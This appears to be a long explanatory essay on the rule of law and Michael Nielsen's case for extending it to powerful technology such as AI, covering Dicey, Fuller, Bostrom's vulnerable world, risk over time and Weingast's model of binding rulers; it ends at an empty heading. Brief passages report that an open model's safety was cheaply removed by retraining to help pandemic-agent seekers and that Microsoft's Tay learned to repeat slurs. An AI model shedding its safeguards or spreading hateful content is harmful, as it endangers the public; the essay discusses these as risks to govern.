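# Building a rule of law for powerful technology, and making it last

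## What the rule of law is

The rule of law is a condition in which those who hold power exercise it under public, general and stable rules that bind them as well as everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) traces the idea from ancient Greece, where Aristotle compared government by an outstanding individual with government by good laws, to modern liberal politics, where it is an ideal alongside democracy and human rights. Some writers on technology, mostly with AI in mind, now ask whether societies need something equivalent for inventions powerful enough to transform or destroy them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Deciding what an equivalent for technology would be requires a clear idea of the rule of law itself,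 which legal theorists disagree about a good deal.

In 1762 four agents of the British Crown entered the house of John Entick, a clergyman who wrote for a weekly paper hostile to the government, and seized his papers. They had a warrant from Lord Halifax, a secretary of state. Entick sued them for trespass, and the agents had to point to a law that allowed a minister to order such a search, which they failed to do. Entick won on the strength of an opinion by Lord Camden, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas (Arvind and Burset, 2022, *A New Report of Entick v. Carrington (1765)*). The chapter *Legal Constraints* quotes a version of the opinion in which Camden found "no law in this country to justify the defendants".

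In his *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), the jurist Albert Venn Dicey contrasts Voltaire's treatment in France with the remedies he would have had in London. In 1717 the French authorities put Voltaire in the Bastille for a poem he had not written. In 1725 a nobleman's lackeys beat him while their master watched, and the authorities sent him back to the Bastille because he complained. Officials did not have to show a judge that the law allowed either imprisonment. If the same things had happened in London, Dicey argues, Voltaire could have sued the nobleman, the footmen, the policemen and the gaoler, and none of them could have escaped liability by saying they had followed orders.

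Entick certainly won his case, but it is much less certain that Camden laid down the doctrine that a government has only the powers the law expressly gives it. Some judges derive that doctrine from a sentence lawyers often attribute to Camden, "If it is law, it will be found in our books". The sentence comes from a report published in 1781, sixteen years after the judgment. Arvind and Burset found a manuscript report, which they think more reliable, that lacks the sentence, and a second manuscript at Lincoln's Inn lacks it too.

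### Rule of law and rule by law

Theorists call it rule by law when rulers use law as a tool over others but do not let it bind them. Thomas Hobbes defended something close to this in the seventeenth century. He thought that a sovereign should publish common rules so that people would know what belonged to whom, but that binding the sovereign by them would harm peace. A cruder version appears in a remark attributed to Óscar Benavides, president of Peru in the 1930s: "For my friends everything. For my enemies the law."

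The legal theorist Kristen Rundle, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on, suggests that the rule of law differs from rule by law in who owes obligations to whom. Under rule by law, the obligations are almost entirely those of subjects to their ruler, while under the rule of law the ruler owes obedience too.

A government can use legislation to weaken the rule of law, so counting statutes won't show whether a country has it. In *Pressures Old and New*, Martin Krygier describes how elected governments with authoritarian aims now work through conventional legal means. They pass laws that expand central power, make courts less independent and put loyalists in key posts, where they remain even after their party loses office. His example is the Polish government that lost the 2023 election.

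The distinction is less sharp than the two phrases make it sound. A ruler who governs through published rules, and judges people only by those rules, lets them plan to some extent, even if he exempts himself. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus therefore prefers a "continuum of legality", on which a government's place depends on how far people can actually turn to the law for protection against power. That seems more useful for describing real governments, many of which obey the law in some matters and evade it in others.

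### Dicey's three meanings

Dicey did not coin "the rule of law", but he made it a standard phrase among English-speaking lawyers. He gave it three meanings.

First, the state may punish a person, or harm his body or property, only for a distinct breach of law established before the ordinary courts. Dicey contrasted this with wide official discretion, because "wherever there is discretion there is room for arbitrariness".

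His second meaning is equality before the law. Every official, from the prime minister down to a constable or a tax collector, answers in the ordinary courts for acts done without legal justification, just as a private citizen would. Orders from a superior, even the King, are no defence. Soldiers and clergy may have extra duties under special codes, but they still have the ordinary duties of citizens.

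The third meaning concerns where rights come from. Dicey argued that the principles of England's constitution are generalisations from court decisions about particular people. He thought this mattered because judges who decide cases have to provide remedies, which people who draft declarations can forget to do. The French constitution of 1791 proclaimed liberty of conscience and of the press, but within a few years those rights hardly existed. The English Habeas Corpus Acts gave a prisoner a way to make his gaoler justify the detention before a judge. Dicey rated them "worth a hundred constitutional articles", even though they declared no rights.

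The political theorist Judith Shklar called Dicey's account an "outburst of Anglo-Saxon parochialism". Dicey also played down the differences between officials and citizens. Officials need special powers, and special restraints to go with them. There is a good case for letting them do only what the law authorises, whereas citizens may do whatever it does not forbid. Dicey's hostility to discretion is even harder to defend. Read broadly, it would rule out any discretion in licensing a business. The administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis replied that modern government needs discretion, so legislatures should authorise and structure it. Dicey also openly stated that Parliament could change any law, and this gap in his account left the strongest body in the country without legal limits.

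The second meaning has held up best, but it is not enough on its own. *The Rule of Law and its Limits* explains the legal philosopher Raz's point that "all government acts must have legal authority" is close to a tautology, since an act without authority is not an act of the government. A statute could also authorise a minister to do anything he pleased. Theorists after Dicey therefore looked more closely at what the laws themselves have to be like.

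### Fuller's eight requirements and Raz's knife

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known answer in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He set out eight requirements for governing people through rules:

- **General.** A speed limit covers every driver; an act that confiscates the estate of one named man does not qualify.
- **Public.** A ministry cannot fine people under a tax rule that it keeps in a drawer.
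- **Prospective.** A parliament cannot in June make a crime of what people did in March.
- **Clear.** A ban on "improper conduct" tells nobody what to avoid.
- **Consistent.** One statute orders shops to keep their sales records for five years, and another orders them to destroy the same records after one.
- **Possible to obey.** An order to register by noon is useless if the only office opens at two.
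- **Stable.** Importers cannot plan around a customs duty that changes every week.
- **Applied as announced.** The law gives tenants thirty days' notice, and the bailiffs come after three.

Fuller introduced the list through an imaginary king, Rex, who fails to make law in each of these eight ways. According to Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), he concluded that total failure in even one of them leaves no legal system at all. Partial failure does not have this effect, and every actual legal system has some.

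These properties matter partly because they make the law predictable. Fuller also held that judging people by secret or retroactive laws shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination", because it treats them as things to manage instead of as agents who can understand a rule and follow it. He suspected that legality discourages cruelty too, since even vicious regimes hesitate to write their worst acts into public statutes. This last claim is weak, because the slave codes of the American South and the apartheid laws of South Africa were public and general in form, and officials enforced them.

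Joseph Raz drew the opposite lesson from such cases. In a 1977 essay he compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. Sharpness makes a knife good at cutting, whatever its owner means to cut, and clear, stable and open laws make a legal system good at guiding conduct, whatever its purposes. He accepted that an undemocratic system with racial segregation and religious persecution might, in principle, conform to the rule of law better than any Western democracy, a claim McIlwaine disputes in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*.

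Raz cared about the wrong of segregation, but he wanted to keep the rule of law distinct from other ideals. He argued that if "the rule of law" means the rule of good law, then explaining it takes a complete social philosophy, and the phrase has no useful meaning of its own. Late in life he moved some way from his earlier view that the rule of law, like a sharp knife, can serve good or bad ends. Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) quotes his later conclusion that the rule of law tends to secure government that acts "with the manifest intention of serving the interests of the governed". He still allowed for honest mistakes about what those interests are, so this falls well short of a guarantee of rights.

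### Rights, hearings and tempered power

Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, thought the thin view defied common sense. In his 2010 book he argued that a state "which savagely represses or persecutes sections of its people" does not observe the rule of law, even if detailed and duly enacted laws govern how it transports those people to camps. He thought the definition should include respect for human rights, and many judges and campaigning organisations agree.

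The usual objection to including rights in the definition is that everyone will then want to add a favourite ideal. Defenders of property and free markets have as good a claim to include theirs as defenders of social justice do, and the phrase ends up meaning whatever its user approves of. Dyzenhaus also argues that in oppressive legal systems, the formal and procedural rules are what allow victims to find and use any protection that the law contains. A definition that treats such systems as having no rule of law at all could hide that. The narrower definition seems better for analysis, provided that nobody takes "this country has the rule of law" to mean "this country is just".

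Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, argues that the rule of law also requires fair procedure, which is distinct from both rights and form. He noticed that people who demand the rule of law are seldom asking for laws to be general or prospective. Advocates for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay, for example, wanted hearings. He therefore added to Fuller's eight principles a list of ten procedural requirements that the government must meet before it imposes a penalty or serious loss on anyone. They include an impartial tribunal, an independent and legally trained judge, a lawyer with time to prepare, the chance to confront witnesses and present evidence, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. Raz's list had included independent courts and fair hearings, but largely as means of getting the law applied correctly. Waldron also values a hearing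 because it treats the person as someone with a point of view on how the rule applies to him, rather than as an object to be dealt with, like a dilapidated house.

Krygier thinks all such lists start in the wrong place. He would first say what the rule of law is for, which in his view is to reduce arbitrary power. He prefers to call this "tempering" power. Tempered steel is stronger than its untempered elements, and Krygier wants power that is strong, balanced by other powers and fit for good uses. Limits alone will not produce that, since failed states have weak governments and their citizens do not enjoy the rule of law.

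Brian Tamanaha, another legal theorist, objects that the rule of law has no single purpose. He argues that it evolved over centuries from a mixture of beliefs, interests and accidents, without a designer, so a theorist who names its purpose is projecting his own priorities. Krygier accepts this history but replies that he is describing an achievement worth having, however it came about, and that other benefits such as security and trust are unlikely to survive where the powerful can act as they please.

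In practice, Krygier would choose institutions only after settling the goal and studying local circumstances. From the early 1990s, governments and international bodies instead spent billions of dollars exporting standard packages of courts and codes, with results that "have not often been glorious". The drawback of his approach is that "arbitrary" is a vague word, while Fuller's list at least gives an observer something to check.

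### The institutions, and how they come apart

Under any definition, the rule of law depends on people to uphold it, most visibly in courts. Waldron defines a court as an impartial body that applies society's rules to particular people after hearing both sides, and he would not call anything a legal system without one. The test of a court's independence is whether the government ever loses. The historian E. P. Thompson alarmed his fellow Marxists by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good". One of his reasons was that the government sometimes lost in court in eighteenth-century England.

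Legislatures make general rules in advance. Aristotle favored this because lawmakers can deliberate at length, while judges must decide at short notice. But a legislature can also undermine the rule of law by exempting officials from liability or barring courts from reviewing what ministers do. American judges guard against this by treating unconstitutional statutes as void, which Dicey, despite his attachment to Parliament, called the only adequate safeguard yet invented.

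An independent legal profession matters because much modern law is too technical for most people to use alone, and a person in dispute with the state needs a lawyer whom the state does not control. Finally, the rule of law depends on the officials who carry out orders. The men who searched Entick's house on Halifax's orders were personally liable, because superior orders are no defence. That liability gives subordinates a selfish reason to ask whether an order is lawful, and to refuse if it is not.

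England put these parts together slowly. Magna Carta declared in 1215 that no free man should be imprisoned except by the judgment of his peers or the law of the land. The Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 gave prisoners a more dependable remedy, the settlement of 1688-89 subordinated the Crown to Parliament, and the judgment in Entick's case came in 1765. Dicey thought it absurd to say that such a constitution simply grew, since people made every piece of it. But they did so in separate fights, mostly over particular grievances.

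Undoing them can take much less time. In July 1934, less than eighteen months after Hitler became chancellor, his cabinet issued a one-sentence law declaring that the political killings of the preceding days had been lawful. Fuller denied that the Nazi dictatorship had law at all, partly because of retroactive statutes like this one, judges who ignored the terms of the laws they claimed to enforce, and terror in the streets. In 2007 Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, removed dozens of senior judges. Lawyers led protests across the country, and by 2009 the judges, including the chief justice, were back on the bench.

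## Why powerful technology is said to need its own rule of law

The rule of law grew up as a restraint on rulers and their officials. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues, most fully in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), that scientific progress is creating another kind of power, which present institutions may be unable to restrain. Companies and small groups can hold it as well as governments, and AI systems may come to hold it themselves. Most of his examples concern superintelligence, but he means the argument to cover technology in general. It runs roughly as follows:

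1. People who understand nature deeply enough to do great good with it can also use that understanding to do great harm.
2. As the knowledge spreads and becomes cheaper to apply, more people can do the harm.
3. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent only part of it.
4. People survived earlier increases in destructive power because their institutions improved too.
5. Institutions therefore have to improve again, and go on improving for as long as technology does.

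This conclusion is about institutions in general, so the argument needs another step to reach the rule of law. But most of the disagreement is about the premises.

### Why useful knowledge is also dangerous

Quantum mechanics underlies modern semiconductors, materials science and much of molecular biology, as well as nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, doubts that physicists could have provided the benefits without making the bomb possible. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives an example from biology. A researcher who wants to use a virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells has to learn how viruses get past the immune system and how to keep side effects from killing the patient. Someone with the same knowledge could instead make the virus more deadly. He concedes that this link between benefit and harm is only a rule of thumb, and that it fits nuclear weapons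 poorly, since a chain reaction can't be adjusted in either direction in the same way.

John von Neumann, a mathematician on the US Atomic Energy Commission, had reached the same view in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He thought useful and harmful techniques lay "everywhere so close together" that nobody could separate them for long, and that governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science gained perhaps five years. He argued that a ban on a dangerous technology would need worldwide enforcement, because whoever broke it would gain a military advantage. But a world with an authority able to enforce such a ban would already have solved its international problems.

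Von Neumann also argued that geographic and political expansion had absorbed the tensions caused by earlier technology. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, faster machines and communications mostly let people do larger things in the same time, and industry spread over new territory and into larger political units. By 1955 the effects of technology were reaching across the whole earth, which left nowhere to expand.

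Some of his forecasts were poor. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that large-scale intervention in the climate would probably be happening by then. But in his closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study reprints in *Of Historical Note*, he warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong, so he advised readers not to take either the present difficulties or the proposed reforms too seriously.

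If knowledge is dual-use, one response is to build tools that refuse to help with harmful uses. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The model was very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. But the developers released it and its training code openly, and warned that further training might undo the protection. Companies working on gene therapy would have a good commercial reason to do that training. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available language model so that it was far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

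These cases are good evidence that safeguards on openly released models are cheap to remove, but weaker evidence about models that a company keeps on its own computers. Nielsen expects that difference to matter only for a while, because the cost of building a model of a given ability falls quickly. GPT-3 was huge and expensive in 2020, and within four years many openly available models were far better.

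### Recipes for ruin and the vulnerable world

Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one, though the crude nuclear bomb may come closest. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way of making a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published Taylor's remarks, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because governments control the fissile material.

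Ignorance may be the only protection against some dangerous recipes. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium, each grain with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release oxygen. If a chemist worked out how to light the sand, the fire could spread wherever there was sand. Nielsen uses the example to show that a recipe can seem absurd until somebody understands the relevant science. A recipe's danger also depends on its surroundings, since a pathogen that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune.

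The best-known version of this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

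His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". This phrase covers three facts about the present world:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
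- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies. A black ball also doesn't have to be cheap, so the term covers more than recipes for ruin.

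He sorts vulnerabilities by how disaster would come about. In the first kind, Type-1, destruction is too easy. He imagines a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but a large population would probably include hundreds who do. How easy is too easy depends on the damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, but if the same effort produced a disease that kills billions, one successful group would be enough to cause disaster.

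In Type-2a, powerful actors have a reason to use their destructive capabilities. During the Cold War, missile submarines made it very hard for either superpower to destroy the other's arsenal in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a motive to strike first, for fear that the other would. In Type-2b, a great many people each contribute a little to the damage. Greenhouse gases would be an example if the climate were several times more sensitive to them than it is.

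Type-0 is accidental devastation by a technology that even well-coordinated people would have decided to use. Scientists have made the kind of error that could cause this. In 1954 the designers of the American bomb Castle Bravo expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Physicists had also calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, where an error could have been devastating.

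These dangers need different restraints. Better policing of small groups would not restrain a superpower with a motive to strike first, and policing cannot correct a mistaken calculation that everyone believes. Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology in general or changing the range of human motives, and more in preventive policing and stronger global governance.

The hypothesis may or may not be true, as Bostrom himself says, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen believes that under present institutions somebody will probably discover a recipe for ruin one day. He suspects that people's views on this depend on their training, and that economists have little sense of how much undiscovered power the physical world holds. Intuition is weak evidence for either side. But much of the case for better institutions does not depend on undiscovered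 recipes, because nuclear arsenals and greenhouse gases already exist, and both are milder versions of dangers on Bostrom's list.

### What companies will and will not make safe

Companies provide a lot of safety without anyone forcing them to. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could do anything. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. The industry had already made the larger improvements, so only ones of that size were left.

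A plane crash is sudden and public, and it kills customers, so it quickly costs airlines and manufacturers money. Companies have much less reason to act if the harm is slow or hidden, or if it falls on people who are not their customers. Asbestos and air pollution are examples. Nielsen uses the term "non-market safety" for safety that companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying.

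Refrigerators show both kinds. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). This solved the problem that buyers could see, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and governments needed a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to address it.

AI companies face a similar mixture of incentives. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Failures like this gave later developers a commercial reason to work on technical alignment, methods that make a system do what its users intend and refuse what society finds unacceptable. Nielsen counts most of that work as market safety. Developers have much less reason to address a capability that lies hidden in a model for years and is eventually misused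 by somebody else. Nielsen also argues that alignment work makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, because it makes them easier to sell. That claim is much more disputable, but the distinction between market and non-market safety does not depend on it.

Economists would usually try to correct the incentive with a tax equal to the harm done to others. Nielsen thinks a tax on AI danger is worth attempting but acknowledges that it would be difficult. Even for carbon, where emissions can be measured, the Obama administration put the social cost of a tonne at roughly $50, the Trump administration at under $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. Nobody can yet measure how much harm an AI model might eventually make possible.

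Fire is Nielsen's main example of how a society provides safety when something dangerous is cheap and everywhere. One person can start a fire at no cost and kill many others. Governments and builders secure the surroundings with fire codes, resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, rather than trying to invent a match that lights only candles. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on defence against fire, roughly five times the $55 billion it lost to fire. Together, the spending and losses came to about 1.9% of national output.

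He concludes that safe AI will require changes to the world outside the AI system. The comparison with fire has limits. Fire codes developed over a very long time, after many fires that each burned a building or a city but left people elsewhere to learn from it. Governments also do not secure the surroundings against every danger. With nuclear weapons, they guard the fissile material, which is closer to controlling matches than to fireproofing buildings. Where a technology depends on something scarce, guarding it may be far cheaper than protecting everything else.

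### How good the record is

In a postscript of June 2025, Nielsen sets out the optimist's case. Someone living in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would have expected widespread destruction. Instead, institutions improved, and Nielsen lists the rule of law first among the improvements, followed by democracy and the separation of powers. In an earlier essay, he points out that violence between individuals declined over the past four centuries, even though that was when technology did most to increase their power.

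This only loosely supports the claim that institutions matter. The postscript's point about history is only a suggestion, with no estimate of how much of the fall in violence the rule of law caused. Rising wealth may account for some of it. The improvements were also slow. England took five and a half centuries to get from Magna Carta to the judgment in Entick's case, and a technology that spreads within a decade leaves no time for such gradual change.

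An optimist can reply that people do not need to foresee every danger, since they have a good record of solving problems as they arise. Nielsen concedes much of this. He thinks that for each failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He even expects the same approach to work well for AI in the short term. But he worries about a sudden jump in capability, which can surprise even people with technical training. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Solving problems as they arise also requires that people survive the first one well enough to learn from it.

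A clean record is weak evidence about rare events. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk had been 1% each year, there would still have been a 44% chance that no state would use one in that time.

Small risks add up over long periods. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

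| Risk each year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

A catastrophe with a yearly risk of 0.1% is more likely than not to happen within a thousand years, even though the yearly risk sounds tolerable and most people alive at any time would never see the catastrophe. Keeping the thousand-year risk below 10% would require a yearly risk below about one in 9,500.

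The figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the yearly risk. Uncertainty about that risk also changes the result. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% a year, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years drops from 63% to 43%.

How the risk changes over time matters even more. If it starts at 0.1% a year and falls by one hundredth of its value every year, the chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 9.5%, the same as for one century at a constant 0.1% a year. Institutions that hold a danger steady at a low level will therefore probably fail eventually, while those that keep reducing it may not. This is the best reason to think that institutions must keep improving. Nielsen adds that the task would continue even if machines replaced people, since the machines would have to worry about their own successors.

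### Objections about pace and about method

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies through gradual adoption, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags far behind invention. If they are right, institutions have more time than Nielsen fears, because they largely decide how fast AI's effects arrive.

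A later statement brings the two sides closer, as Nielsen could agree with nearly all of its main points. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly the transformation happens. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but say these need serious reform. They treat alignment as only one of several defences and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

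The remaining disagreement is about whether the obstacles that slow beneficial uses also slow harmful ones. A hospital that wants to use an AI system has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators. A group planning an attack skips these steps, but it still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The absence of home-made nuclear bombs suggests that such obstacles can hold for decades. The argument from slow adoption is therefore strong for the economy at large but much weaker for deliberate misuse, where it depends on which physical bottlenecks remain.

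In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the way researchers study these dangers. They argue that the most influential approach to existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential, depends on moral views that few people share. They also criticise its ambiguous definitions, its neglect of established methods of risk assessment and its support for dangerous remedies. They want a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations.

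Their criticism of the moral outlook weakens the argument only a little, because someone who cares only about people alive today still has enough reason to want protection from pandemics and nuclear war. Their complaint about methods is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the yearly risk. Their warning about remedies is the most serious of the three, because fear of catastrophe can persuade people to accept powers they would otherwise refuse, and those powers can do great harm even if the catastrophe never comes.

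### What the rules would have to do

That danger explains why the argument calls for the rule of law and not just better institutions. A dictatorship with competent scientists and a large secret police might be able to control a dangerous technology. But whoever can inspect every laboratory and shut down any data centre has enormous power over everyone else, and may use it for other purposes. Nielsen thinks safety often requires surveillance, but sees that it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. If the people who restrain technology are not restrained themselves, the result is rule by law.

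In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), the legal scholar Roger Brownsword gives a reason for putting this task ahead of other regulation. He argues that regulators' first responsibility is to protect the global commons, the conditions that make human life and agency possible. Their second is to protect the particular values of their own community, and their third is to balance competing interests such as innovation and privacy. The ordering is persuasive, since people need those conditions whatever else they want. But it could also become a pretext, because a government can describe almost anything as a threat to the commons. Including agency in the commons gives some protection against this, since a regulator who kept people alive by controlling everything they did would also be damaging the commons.

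Nobody has a full design. Nielsen says he would love to outline a "grand program", but "we're nowhere near having such a program". He recommends working on partial ideas anyway, because a serious disaster could quickly turn proposals that now seem hopeless into realistic ones. Von Neumann likewise thought it unreasonable to demand a complete recipe in advance and asked only for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

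The argument does at least indicate what a design would have to achieve. A rule of law for powerful technology would need to:

1. bind the strongest actors, since a superpower with a motive to strike first can do more damage than any small group;
2. work across borders, because pathogens and greenhouse gases cross them, and a ban in one country rewards another that ignores it;
3. keep pace with technology, which may now change far faster than the institutions that protected earlier societies;
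4. let others check compliance, since the harms that companies neglect are often the ones that are hard to see;
5. provide fair enforcement, so that people with the power to stop a dangerous project cannot use it against whomever they like;
6. cover AI agents, because a system that acts on its own can do as much harm as one that follows a person's orders;
7. last for centuries, because even a small yearly risk becomes a large one if protection lapses or stops improving;
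8. stay open to revision, since early judgements about new technology are usually wrong, even though rules that are easy to correct are also easier to abolish.

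## Getting the strongest actors to accept limits

A government could license and inspect every small AI laboratory in the country while exempting its own military programme and one favoured company. Even if the rules were public, clear and stable, this would be rule by law rather than the rule of law. The strongest actors have to be bound first, because inspectors and judges can do little to restrain someone who can dismiss them.

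There is no higher authority to make the strongest actor obey. Appointing a stronger enforcer only moves the problem, since the enforcer then needs limits too. Political scientists have therefore looked for self-enforcing rules, which each powerful party has an interest in obeying because of how the others will respond to a breach. The best-known account, *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997), treats the protection of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens.

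### A ruler and two groups

Weingast's model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can survive the opposition of one group but not of both.

1. The ruler decides whether to seize wealth from a group.
2. A and B each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to resist or stand aside.
3. If both resist, the seizure fails and the ruler falls. If only one resists, the seizure succeeds, and that group has wasted its effort.

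Some illustrative numbers make the incentives clear. Each group has an income of 8 a year when the ruler leaves it alone. A seizure costs the victim 3, and resisting costs 1 whether or not it works. The ruler's office is worth 4 a year to him, and a successful seizure adds 2. If he moves against A, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both resist | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Only A resists | 4 | 8 | 6 |
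| Only B resists | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Neither resists | 5 | 8 | 6 |

B gets 8 by standing aside and 7 by resisting, whatever A does. A and the ruler can both work this out, so the ruler seizes the 3 from A, and A gives it up rather than lose another 1 in a hopeless fight. If they play the game only once, neither group has any protection, even though the two together could remove him.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that a ruler who gets away with robbing A will rob B every year after. Standing aside saves B 1 now but costs it 3 in each later year. If B values each year's income at a fraction *d* of the same income a year earlier, the later losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which is more than 1 whenever *d* is above a quarter. So B will resist unless it is very short-sighted. In general, if resisting costs *c* now and B expects to lose *L* in each later year once the limits collapse,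 B should resist when *d* is above *c*/(*c* + *L*).

B will still hold back if it doubts that A will join in, and the two groups may disagree about what counts as a breach. One may see a new tax as robbery while the other thinks it fair. A written constitution or a famous declaration helps by publicly setting limits on the ruler. The limits don't have to be ideal, but each group must be able to see when the ruler breaks them, and know that the other can see it too. Dragu and Polborn apply the same idea to administrators. If everyone knows which government actions the law forbids, an official who receives an unlawful order has some reason to expect that his colleagues will refuse it as well. This check could disappear if AI systems replaced the officials.

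The ruler's obvious response is to divide the groups. If he can convince B that he will only ever rob A, then *L* is zero and B has no selfish reason to resist. If he shares the proceeds, B gains by helping him. The model therefore doesn't guarantee the rule of law. It also allows a stable tyranny over one group with the support of the other, which is roughly what Benavides offered his friends in Peru.

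### England after 1688

England in the 1680s came close to this pattern. The Crown reissued the charters of many towns to shut its Whig opponents out of Parliament. Those towns elected 104 members in the middle of the decade, and only one was a Whig. James II then turned on his own supporters, the Tories, and the two parties joined to remove him in 1688. The Declaration of Rights publicly set out what conduct would justify removing another king.

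Earlier attempts to bind the Crown had failed. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) describe how Parliament restricted royal monopolies in 1624, after the courts had ruled against them. The Stuart kings found ways around both the statute and the rulings, and dismissed judges who decided against them. They also broke agreements with lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, but the loan was not repaid until 1628. He also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number. He sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

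A king who can break any promise will struggle to get people to trust him. Economists call a promise credible when the person making it will still have reason to keep it later. Limits can therefore benefit the strong actor who accepts them, and North and Weingast think this benefit helped the settlement of 1688-89 last. The king, William III, had reason to fear removal, since his opponents had dethroned two kings in forty years. In return for accepting limits, he also got enough tax revenue from Parliament to fight a major war against France, which he very much wanted to do.

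Parliament could not act as the king had. Only the Crown could propose spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The Bank of England, which lenders to the government formed in 1694, was another restraint. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once, so a default would have been public and expensive.

North and Weingast's main evidence is the change in government borrowing. Before the revolution, the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at interest rates of 6% to 30%.

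| Date | Government debt | Interest on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | no comparable loan |
| 1694-95 | £8.4 million | 14% and 8% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720-21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730-31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

Debt rose from 2-3% of national output to about 40% in nine years, while interest rates fell. When a borrower wants far more money and still pays a lower rate, lenders have probably come to see him as safer.

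Later work has weakened part of this. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high after 1688 and even rose for some decades. Rates fluctuated widely for much of the eighteenth century, and some economic historians date the lasting fall to the peace of 1713. Stasavage found that the government's credibility varied with which party controlled the two houses of Parliament, so the settlement had not secured it permanently. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still thinks the revolution was a turning point, but because of different reforms.

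The amount of lending is stronger evidence of trust than the interest rate. People who expected to lose their money would hardly have lent the government nearly £16 million in nine years. But Parliament also earmarked new taxes to pay the interest, so the constitution was not the only reason they lent. Most likely, the settlement made it possible to trust the government, and lenders took about a generation to do so.

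### Why elites bind themselves first

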